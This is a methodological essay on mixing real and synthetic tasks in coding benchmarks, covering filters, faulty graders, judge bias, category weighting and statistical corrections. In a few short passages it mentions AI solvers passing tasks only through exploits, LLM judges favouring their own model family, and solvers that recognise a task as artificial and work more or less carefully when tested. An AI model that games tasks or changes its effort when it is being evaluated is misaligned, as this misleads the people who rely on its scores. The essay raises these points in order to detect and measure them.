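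Some filters keep only the tasks that separate models, which exaggerates the differences between them. *ContextBench* (2026), for example, drops coding tasks on which strong and weak models perform alike. The exaggeration can be large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has a Hard split of 51 tasks, chosen using models' failures and a further expert audit. OpenAI's Astra solves 46 of them and Google's Gemini solves 30, a gap of 31 percentage points. The two are tied on the other 591 tasks, so the gap on the whole benchmark is only 2.5 points.

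Mahmud also made a hard subset for the hardware benchmark from the 22 pairs of modules on which at least half of the twelve models made a mistake. Because those models' errors determined the selection, Mahmud presents the subset as a target for future models, not as an unbiased measure of the current ones. The same treatment would suit hard subsets in other benchmarks.

In a mixed benchmark, filtering only one source creates a source effect. *BenchEvolver* (2026) turned programming problems that models could already solve into harder ones, using a pool of eight models to keep them challenging. On its hard split, the average pass rate fell from 87.0% on the original problems to 45.7% on the new ones. Some of this gap comes from selection, since the original problems were chosen because models found them easy and the new ones because models found them hard. Builders comparing real and synthetic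 tasks should apply the same difficulty filter to both, or calculate the source effect before filtering either.

Tasks that every model fails need an audit, because sound and broken ones get the same score. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 such tasks. It found 78 that appeared sound, 14 with broken oracles, 8 limited by the test infrastructure and 4 that a solver could pass only through an exploit. For the other 21, nobody had established that a solution existed. Keeping all 125 would reward bad task design, but the tasks most useful for testing future models would be lost if all were dropped.

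Removing a small share of the data may do little harm. Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of their conversation pairs because a human audit had found that faulty labels were concentrated there, and the ranking of judges hardly changed. They also removed pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, since these don't help rank the judges. In a coding benchmark, however, tasks that all agents pass or all fail still affect the pass rate, so a builder who wants to report how much real work an agent can do has to keep them.

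### Filters that rely on one model

Builders can also use a model to find tasks that give away their answers, but such a filter removes only the tasks whose clues that model can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight different orders, and removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

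Haiku's 20.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because the filter also removed items that Haiku had answered correctly by luck. The same effect lowers the panel models' scores in the invented example.

The result also applies to leak checks on synthetic issue reports, in which a second model tries to guess the fix from the report alone. That model should be at least as strong as the best solver, and the builder should repeat the check when stronger solvers appear.

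A filter can also favour the wrong kind of task. Huang and colleagues first tried keeping only questions that models could not answer without the source text. The remaining questions were about registration fees and edition numbers, which tested memory of the source rather than knowledge of Taiwan. A benchmark builder who keeps only code questions that require access to the repository could end up with similar trivia, such as version numbers.

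Faulty tasks that a filter keeps are harder to notice than good tasks that it removes. Huang and colleagues, whose examination questions came from printed papers, used a rule to remove 6,113 that depended on a missing figure. They could check the removed questions for mistakes, but nothing marked the faulty ones that remained. After a second review of all 148 subjects, they withdrew another 2,180, mostly because these also depended on missing figures. A benchmark builder should therefore read a random sample of the tasks that passed every filter.

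### Faults that no test catches

Builders of synthetic bugs usually discard any change that no existing test catches, which moves the benchmark towards well-tested code.

Suppose a generator plants 100 faults in a payments module, where the tests catch 80% of faults, and 100 in a reporting module, where they catch 20%. The benchmark keeps only the faults that the tests catch, so it gets 80 payments tasks and 20 reporting tasks. A solver that can repair 60% of the payments faults and 30% of the reporting faults scores 54% on the benchmark, but it can repair only 45% of all 200 faults. The error could be larger, because the faults that tests miss may be harder to repair than those they catch.

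Comparing the mix of tasks before and after each filter can reveal this problem. Tang and colleagues generated 174 conversation pairs whose flaw was a disorganised answer and 171 whose flaw was an unnecessary refusal. Only 30 of the disorganisation pairs passed all the checks, compared with 140 of the refusal pairs. A checking model can easily confirm that an assistant refused a request, but disorganisation is a matter of degree. Most of the disorganised answers failed because the checking model did not find them disorganised enough.

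To estimate what the test filter removes, a builder can randomly sample the discarded changes and run the original and changed programs on many generated inputs. If the outputs differ, a person decides whether the change is a fault and, if so, turns the difference into a test. The builder can then compare solvers' scores on these faults with their scores on the faults the filter kept. This method can find faults that produce wrong outputs but will miss many that involve timing, memory use or security. The new tests need the same review as any other oracle.

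### Oracles that mark right answers wrong

Mahmud's hardware benchmark began with 120 designs, each with a module that failed its simulation test. An audit found that six of the modules had no logic error. Three failed because of how the simulator handles the first instant of a run. The other three contained an explicit delay, so the correct output arrived after the test had checked for it.

The twelve models judged these six modules 72 times and called them correct 59 times. The benchmark wrongly counted those 59 judgements as missed bugs, and they made up half of all 118 missed bugs. The models seemed to miss 8.2% of bugs with the six modules included and 4.3% without them.

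The faulty oracles also made the bugs of one specially trained code-writing model look unusually hard to see until the audit. Only ten modules came from this model, and they included the three with delays. Most of the twelve reviewing models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs, but nine of them missed none in the other seven modules.

A task may be faulty if strong solvers agree with one another but not with the oracle. All twelve models called one of the six modules correct. Agreement doesn't prove that a task is faulty, because models can share a misconception. Mahmud also looked for modules that had failed only a small part of their test, a check that doesn't depend on the solvers' answers. All twelve models still misjudge one module in the cleaned set, because its specification doesn't match its reference.

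Grader faults can affect some agents more than others. In the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the grader could not install the hidden tests if an agent had edited a supporting file that the tests replace. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way, and none with the repaired grader. An agent that never edited those files would not have been affected. Builders should save every solver's patch so that they can grade it again after such a repair. Correcting a task's request requires new runs, because the solver might have written a different patch for the corrected request. None of the five systems solved one task until its request stated a missing requirement, and then all five did.

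A grader can fail even at finding the answer in a solver's output. Huang and colleagues gave one model the same set of civics questions and graded it in two ways. The model scored 20.8% when the grader searched its free text for an option letter, and 93.9% when it had to put the letter in a marked box. If the real and synthetic tasks in a benchmark have different graders, the source effect includes any difference between the graders. A builder can check for this by grading some answers with both graders.

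### Checklists that models write and judge

Xu and colleagues used checklists written by GPT-5 to grade the code-understanding tasks in SWE-Compass, and no test can reveal an error in those checklists. The tasks are therefore exposed to wrong reference answers, the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The seven generators in those experiments gave wrong answers to about 12% of their own maths questions, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. If 12 of 100 checklist points are wrong and the generator repeats nine of those mistakes as a solver, it gains nine points that a solver with the correct answers loses.

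Giving each generator the others' answers and letting it revise its own raised the share of correct answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Having an expert answer the question from the code before seeing the checklist would be safer.

Judges can also favour output from their own model family. Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assess 1,309 explanations of bugs without telling them which model had written each one. Both rated explanations from their own family more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude's case. The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but nearly all the explanations were good, so they would often have agreed by chance. The reported kappa of 0.54, which corrects for chance agreement, implies a chance rate of about 85%.

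A third model settled the disagreements. A person checked all 50 explanations that the judges had labelled false and confirmed 48 of them as false. The person did not check all the explanations that the judges had accepted, so some false ones could remain.

Adding judges to a validation panel helps only if they can reject bad items. Huang and colleagues found that two of the three judges on one panel approved 92% to 99% of the items they saw. If all three judges must approve an item, such a panel makes almost the same decisions as the third judge alone. If a majority is enough, it approves nearly everything. Benchmark builders can detect this problem by planting wrong answers among those to be judged. To check their answer key, Huang and colleagues used a judge that had caught every planted error in an earlier trial. But planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so a judge that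 catches them all may still miss subtle mistakes.

In experiments by Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, self-bias grew when the generator also did the grading, which is a reason not to use the same model for both.

### Generators that repeat themselves

Asking a generator for more tasks from the same file eventually produces repeats. *SWE-at-Scale* took 50 files and sampled 200 candidate faults from each. Removing duplicate patches left 88% of the direct version's 4,749 usable candidates, but only 62% of those from DeepSeek's model edits. A benchmark that kept the duplicates would count some faults several times, which would favor solvers that are good at those faults and make the error bars too narrow.

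Two patches can also differ in their text and still contain much the same mistake. *SWE-at-Scale* therefore measured how evenly the faults in each file were spread over different types, using entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all types)

Here p is the share of a file's faults that belong to one type, and 2^H is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. After 200 samples per file, the average entropy was 2.06 for the direct version and 1.22 for DeepSeek's edits, equivalent to about 4.2 and 2.3 types. The direct version's entropy was only 0.58 after five samples. Part of the rise comes from having more faults to count, since two or three usable faults can't represent more than two or three types.

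Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, helps only up to a point. With ten samples per file, the entropy more than doubled as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6, then fell at 1.0. The share of usable faults was 69% at a temperature of 0 and 23% at 1.0.

A builder can group faults with the same location, type and failing tests, keep one from each group, and limit the number from any one file. Developers also make some mistakes much more often than others, so removing every repeat would go too far. The mix of fault types in the real tasks is a better guide to how much repetition to allow.

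Repetition can also increase the generator's advantage. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues selected the 50 most varied and the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts. With the independent grader, self-bias was lower on the varied texts than on the repetitive ones, by 0.07 ranks for Gemini, 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Claude. It disappeared only for Claude, so selecting varied tasks does not replace using several generators.

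### Solvers that recognise an artificial task

A solver might also recognise that a task is artificial. It could then search for a line that looks out of place instead of tracing the symptoms. It could also treat the task as a test and work more or less carefully than it would for a developer.

A builder can test whether solvers recognise synthetic tasks by asking each solver, in a separate run, whether a developer or a program caused the fault. If the solver can tell, the builder can remove likely cues, such as the style of the issue text or an unusual comment, and see whether its pass rate changes while the fault stays the same. Comparing pass rates on recognised and unrecognised tasks would be less informative, because an obvious fault may be easy both to recognise and to repair.

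## Combining real and synthetic tasks in one score

A headline score usually averages over several categories of work, and in a mixed benchmark some of those categories contain synthetic tasks. How much the synthetic tasks change the score depends on both their weight and the size of the source effect.

### How a source effect enters the score

Let w be a category's weight, which is its share of the target distribution, so that all the weights add up to 1. Let R be a solver's pass rate on real tasks in the category, e its source effect there, and s the share of the category's tasks that are synthetic. The solver's expected score is

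score = sum of w × (R + s × e) over all categories

If the benchmark used only real tasks, the score would be the sum of w × R. The synthetic tasks therefore shift it by the sum of w × s × e.

Suppose bug fixing has 60% of the weight and uses only real tasks, test writing has 25% and is half synthetic, and deployment has 15% and is entirely synthetic. If the source effect is +8 points for both test writing and deployment, the combined score shifts by 0.25 × 0.5 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.2 points.

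The shift affects the ranking only if it differs between solvers. If solver A's effect is +8 in both categories and solver B's is −2, A's lead over B grows by 2.75 points, which is enough to change many leaderboard placements.

Pooling the two sources within a category makes the shift worse as the benchmark grows. With 20 real tasks and 180 synthetic ones, s is 0.9. Adding 800 synthetic tasks raises s to 0.98 and shrinks the error bar, so the score looks more precise while its bias increases. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where mixing real and synthetic data adds an error that grows with the mismatch between them. The alternative is to estimate the bias from a small real set and subtract it.

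### The SWE-Compass scores, split by how the tasks were made

SWE-Compass takes its tasks in five categories from filtered pull requests. Xu and colleagues constructed the tasks in the other three, which are code understanding, test writing and deployment. The table averages their published scores for ten models, all run in the agent software SWE-Agent. The models date from 2025 and are included only to show the arithmetic.

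| Model | Five filtered categories | Three constructed categories | Plain mean of all eight | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.8 | 44.3 | 33.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.8 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 24.9 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.9 | 28.7 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
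| Qwen3-235B | 15.8 | 27.5 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.1 | 27.3 | 18.4 | 16.5 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.1 | 22.5 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

Every model scores much higher on the constructed categories than on the filtered ones. The two groups rank 40 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-30B are one of the five exceptions. Qwen leads by 1.7 points on the filtered categories, and Gemini leads by 7.6 on the constructed ones. In a combined score, Gemini overtakes Qwen once the constructed categories carry more than about 18% of the weight, or 1.7 / (1.7 + 7.6). Weighting all eight categories equally gives the three constructed ones 37.5%, which puts Gemini ahead.

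Qwen's 1.7-point lead on the filtered categories is only about one and a half standard errors by the rule Wang found for comparing two models, so the two models may be equally good at those categories. Gemini's lead on the other categories is too large to be due to chance.

With different agent software, the ranking of another pair of models depends on how the categories are weighted. In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-480B scores 2.2 points lower than the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B on the filtered categories and 7.5 points higher on the constructed ones. The larger model ranks higher overall if the constructed categories have more than 23% of the weight.

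### What the printed averages weight

The printed averages are 1.3 to 2.2 points below the unweighted means. Xu and colleagues call their average a macro-average across task types, which normally gives each type equal weight, but elsewhere they say they aggregate in a "distribution-aligned" way.

Most of the weights can be inferred from the scores. Every deployment score is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits 200 tasks. The same reasoning gives 212 new features, 224 enhancements, 542 bug fixes, 174 refactorings and 201 performance tasks, which leaves 447 tasks for code understanding and test writing. If those two categories split the remainder roughly equally, weighting each category by its number of tasks reproduces all ten printed averages to within 0.1 points.

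Bug fixing therefore seems to have 27% of the weight instead of an eighth, and the constructed categories have about 32%, still above the 18% at which Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the smaller Qwen model. But the choice of weights reverses the order of another close pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash is just ahead of Qwen3-235B in the plain mean and just behind it in the printed average.

One of the averages in the table for Claude Code, 21.6 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, looks like a misprint. Weighting by task count gives about 20.4. Readers could catch such errors easily if benchmark builders listed the weights and task counts beside the scores.

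### Why the split does not show that synthesis distorted the scores

The gap of 10 to 19 points between the two groups can't be read as the effect of task source, because no category in SWE-Compass has both real and synthetic tasks to compare. Code understanding may be easier than adding a feature, whether the tasks are real or synthetic.

The metrics differ too. In four of the filtered categories, a solver passes or fails each task. Performance tasks are also pass-or-fail, but the new code has to both pass a test and run in less than 80% of the original time. Code understanding and test writing tasks give partial credit. In code understanding, a solver that covers seven out of ten checklist points in every answer scores 70% without fully answering any question. In test writing, even the developers' own tests rarely reach full line coverage.

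Programming language may also be confounded with category. Xu and colleagues name coverage tools only for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so the test-writing tasks may cover fewer languages than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 52.7% on Java tasks and 17.2% on TypeScript tasks, a larger difference than that between the two groups of categories.

Gemini leads Qwen by 13.4 points in code understanding, 6.0 in test writing and 3.5 in deployment, so more than half of its lead comes from code understanding. Gemini may be better at explaining code, its answers may suit the judging model, or GPT-5 may have written questions of a kind that Gemini handles well. The published scores are consistent with all three explanations, but only the last would be an effect of using synthetic questions.

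Xu and colleagues claim that the synthetic tasks are consistent with real ones, but they report no test of this. Their experts checked every sampled task for "semantic consistency", which meant that its commit, request, container and tests belonged together. A task can pass that check and still be unlike anything a developer would ask for.

### Correcting a score with an overlap set

To tell these explanations apart, the builder needs an overlap set of real and synthetic tasks in the same category, scored with the same metric. The builder can then publish the two scores side by side, and correct the synthetic score if the overlap set is large enough.

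Suppose a solver scores 51% on 200 synthetic test-writing tasks. On a separate overlap set, the builder has measured a source effect of +8 points with a standard error of 5, roughly what twelve solvers on 50 well-matched pairs would give. The corrected score is 51 − 8, or 43%. The standard error of the original 51% is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 200), or 3.5 points, and the two errors combine as

√(3.5² + 5²) ≈ 6.1 points

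The 95% interval is about 31% to 55%. Without the correction, the builder would have reported 44% to 58%, which is much narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty about the bias.

The wide interval matters less in a headline score. Suppose test writing has 25% of the weight, and the solver scores 40% on the other categories, which are all real, with a standard error of 2 points. The correction lowers the headline score from 42.8% to 40.8% and raises its standard error from 1.7 to 2.1 points. Test writing then contributes as much uncertainty as all the other categories together.

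The correction assumes that this solver's source effect equals the average of the twelve. It also subtracts the same 8 points from every solver, so it can correct the level of the scores but not the ranking. To correct the ranking, the builder has to measure each solver's effect separately, and with 50 tasks per source those measurements are usually too noisy.

The correction should be in log-odds near the ends of the scale, because subtracting 8 percentage points would take a solver's score from 5% to −3%. A drop from 51% to 43% is 0.32 in log-odds. The same log-odds drop takes a score of 5% to 3.7% and a score of 95% to 93.2%.

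### When the synthetic tasks add anything

The 50 real tasks in the overlap set already give an estimate of the solver's real score, with a standard error of 7 points at a 43% pass rate. The corrected score reduces the standard error only slightly, to 6.1 points, and requires the builder to assume that all solvers share one source effect.

A method called prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption. It combines a small sample of expensive measurements with a large sample of cheap ones that may be biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out. In a coding benchmark, the expensive measurement is the solver's result on a real task, and the cheap one is its result on the synthetic twin. The builder needs some seeds with both tasks and further seeds with only a synthetic task. The estimate is

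λ × (average synthetic result on the further seeds) + average of (real result − λ × synthetic result) on the paired seeds

The combined score equals the score on the real tasks when λ = 0, and the synthetic score minus this solver's own source effect when λ = 1. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the synthetic tasks are, provided the paired seeds are a random sample of the same kind of seed as the others.

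How much the synthetic tasks help depends on r, the correlation between a solver's results on the two twins. With 50 pairs, 200 further synthetic tasks and similar pass rates on both sources, the standard errors are:

| Correlation between twins | Real tasks only | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 9.0 points | 6.7 points (λ = 0.24) |
| 0.5 | 7.0 points | 7.8 points | 6.3 points (λ = 0.40) |
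| 0.8 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points | 4.9 points (λ = 0.64) |

At a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5, the full correction gives a worse estimate than using the real tasks alone. The best λ always helps, but at 0.3 it helps only as much as adding 5 real tasks would. Results on two different faults in the same file may well be correlated that weakly. Synthetic tasks are worth including in this estimate only if they are close copies of real ones, so a builder should measure the correlation on a few dozen pairs before making hundreds more.

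The best λ for this design is r × 200/250, where r is the correlation and 200/250 is the share of synthetic results that come from the further seeds. If the builder estimates r from the same 50 pairs, the combined estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, so it is safer to take λ from an earlier set of solvers.

### Borrowing a source effect from other categories

Often the category that needs correcting has no real tasks. The builder might then measure source effects in other categories and apply their average. Tan and Zrnic (2026) work out the assumption behind this approach in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*. They call it exchangeability, which means that the new category and the measured ones must be like draws from a single pool, so that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

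Suppose a builder has measured source effects of −4, +2, +6, +9 and +17 points in five categories, and a solver scores 51% on a sixth, entirely synthetic category. The average effect is +6, so the corrected score is 45%. Subtracting the largest and smallest effects instead gives an interval of 34% to 55%.

Under exchangeability, the sixth effect is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, so it has a two-thirds chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the other five. The interval therefore has only that chance of covering the score the solver would have had on a comparable real set. With Tan and Zrnic's method, a 90% interval needs at least 19 other categories, and a 95% interval needs 39. No coding benchmark has that many, and splitting the five categories by language wouldn't solve the problem, because bug fixing in Java and bug fixing in Go are more alike than either is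 like deployment.

The method works better where similar cases are plentiful. Tan and Zrnic tested it on a US election survey that asks people how warmly they feel towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model answered in place of the respondents. Intervals computed as if its answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages. Tan and Zrnic then widened and shifted the intervals using the errors in 33 averages from the previous survey. The adjusted intervals covered the true averages about as often as the 85% target.

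The assumption would be hard to defend in SWE-Compass, because the three constructed categories are the ones with no ready-made oracle, not a random three of the eight. Tan and Zrnic also assume that the same generator made all the synthetic data, whereas Xu and colleagues used a different procedure for each category. The builder can give more weight to more relevant categories, and Tan and Zrnic prove that the coverage then falls by no more than a penalty for the remaining mismatch. But a builder can't calculate that penalty without real tasks in the new category. A borrowed correction is better than none when the other categories resemble the new one, and its error bar should be at least as wide as the spread between them.

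### Tasks that share a seed

All the standard errors so far treat the tasks as independent, but tasks made from the same seed, such as one pull request or one file, are not. If each seed produces k tasks, and results on tasks from the same seed have a correlation of r, then n tasks carry as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 200 tasks from 20 seeds, k is 10. With a correlation of 0.3 the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 tasks are worth about 54.

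| Seeds for 200 tasks | Tasks per seed | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 154 |
| 50 | 4 | 105 |
| 20 | 10 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |

Adding more tasks from the same seeds soon stops improving precision. With 20 seeds, 2,000 tasks would give only as much precision as 65 independent tasks. In the test-writing example, if the 200 tasks came from 20 seeds, the standard error of the 51% would be 6.8 points instead of 3.5, and the corrected score's would be 8.4 points.

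A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for closely related questions. Miller analysed a maths test with 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, and found that the true standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Questions about the same pull request may be just as strongly correlated.

A builder can estimate the effect of the correlation from the task scores. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance of the average. For every pair of tasks in the same cluster, it adds the product of their differences from the average score, divided by n². If a solver tends to pass or fail such tasks together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When one seed supplies tasks in several categories, it is simpler to resample whole seeds with all their tasks and recalculate the weighted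 score each time.

Tasks from different seeds can still be related if they come from the same project. Xu and colleagues report that the 2,000 tasks in SWE-Compass come from 40 repositories, an average of 50 each. If the tasks were spread evenly, a correlation of only 0.05 within a repository would make them equivalent to about 580 independent tasks.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran one model, Qwen3.6, under two conditions and then repeated the analysis with repositories as the unit. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks under one condition than the other. But the tasks came from 11 repositories, five of which showed no difference, and the repository-level result was not quite significant (p = 0.06). On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, at 13.0 points, but it went in the same direction in all 11 repositories and was clearly significant.

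A count of repositories can be misleading if one of them supplies most of the tasks. *RealSWE* therefore calculates an effective number of repositories, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each repository's share of the tasks. If one repository supplies 55% of the tasks and nine others supply 5% each, the effective number is about 3 instead of 10. The same calculation works for seeds.

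The usual formulas for confidence intervals become unreliable when only a few clusters are left. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that they usually make intervals far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. A set of 200 tasks from 20 seeds is well below that limit because it has only 20 clusters.

### A benchmark that labels its mixture

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, are more open about origin than most. Their suite tests agents on coding, web, office and security work, and its coding part has 80 tasks in three families:

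- 34 tasks start from a real commit in an open-source project, and the reference patch is the developers' own fix.
- 24 imitate the public interface of a real library in newly written code, to avoid copying the original.
- 22 are fully synthetic workspaces with data files, 12 for the work of an algorithm engineer and 10 for that of a product manager.

Cai and colleagues wrote new requests for all 80 tasks, turning the original context into a short, casual message from a coworker. Even the 34 tasks with real code therefore have a synthetic request, which labeling a whole task "real" or "synthetic" would hide.

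The coding score is a plain average over the 80 tasks, with no separate scores for each task family. The 46 tasks that don't start from a real commit make up 57.5% of the weight, so a source effect of 10 points on those tasks would change the overall score by almost 6 points. In one of the two agent programs, GPT-5.5 scores 72.9 and GLM-5.2 scores 71.5. A source effect 2.4 points higher for GPT-5.5 than for GLM-5.2 would explain the whole 1.4-point lead, though with 80 tasks, chance could easily explain it too.

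The category scores suggest a large difference between families. Bug fixing, which uses real faults from open-source projects, averages 0.47, while a category of synthetic data pipelines averages 0.94. Cai and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the kind of work: repairing a real repository is difficult programming, while data tasks are hard mainly because of their business meaning. That is plausible, but origin and category vary together here, as they do in SWE-Compass. But tasks that require matching an exact interface also average 0.47, and the example given for the imitation family is one of them, so newly written code isn't always easy.

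Synthetic tasks can also separate models sharply. In product analytics, a category close to the product-manager workspaces, models score from 0.08 to 1.00. Some models ignored an instruction not to count purchases "that happen long afterward", so their code ran without errors but gave the wrong conversion rate. An uneven source effect could easily arise in such a category, and a single average over 80 tasks would hide it.

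Outsiders may be able to do the missing analysis, since Cai and colleagues say that they release every task and the score on each, but they would need to know which family each task belongs to. The dataset's Hugging Face page describes the benchmark as "built from real-world work tasks" and mentions a metadata file for each task, but doesn't break the tasks down by origin. The comparison would also be rough, because with all-or-nothing grading and an average near 70%, the difference in average score between groups of 34 and 46 tasks has a 95% interval of about ±20 points. Partial credit would narrow it somewhat.

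Cai and colleagues do not average across the four parts of the suite, because each part is graded differently. Xu and colleagues could also have kept checklist shares, line coverage and pass rates separate. A builder who still wants one number can at least put the categories on a comparable scale first, for example by setting a pass mark for each, though the choice of pass marks then affects the result.

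### What a mixed benchmark should publish

Most of the calculations above need information that the builder already has and that costs little to release:

- **The origin of each part of every task.** The code, fault, request, reference solution and tests can each come from developers, a program or a model, and the label should name the model.
- **The seed and repository of every task,** with the number of tasks, seeds and repositories in each category. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.
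- **The weights and the reason for them,** precise enough for a reader to recalculate the headline score.
- **The metric for each category,** including whether it gives partial credit and what score the reference solution gets.
- **Scores by category and source,** before any averaging, with standard errors that allow for shared seeds.
- **The overlap set and its results,** with a source effect and interval for each solver. If the builder measured none, the benchmark's description should say so next to any claim that the synthetic tasks match real ones.
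- **Both the raw and the corrected score,** with the size of the correction and the category it came from.
- **Every solver's result on every task,** so that others can change the weights, drop a faulty task or leave out one generator without running the solvers again.
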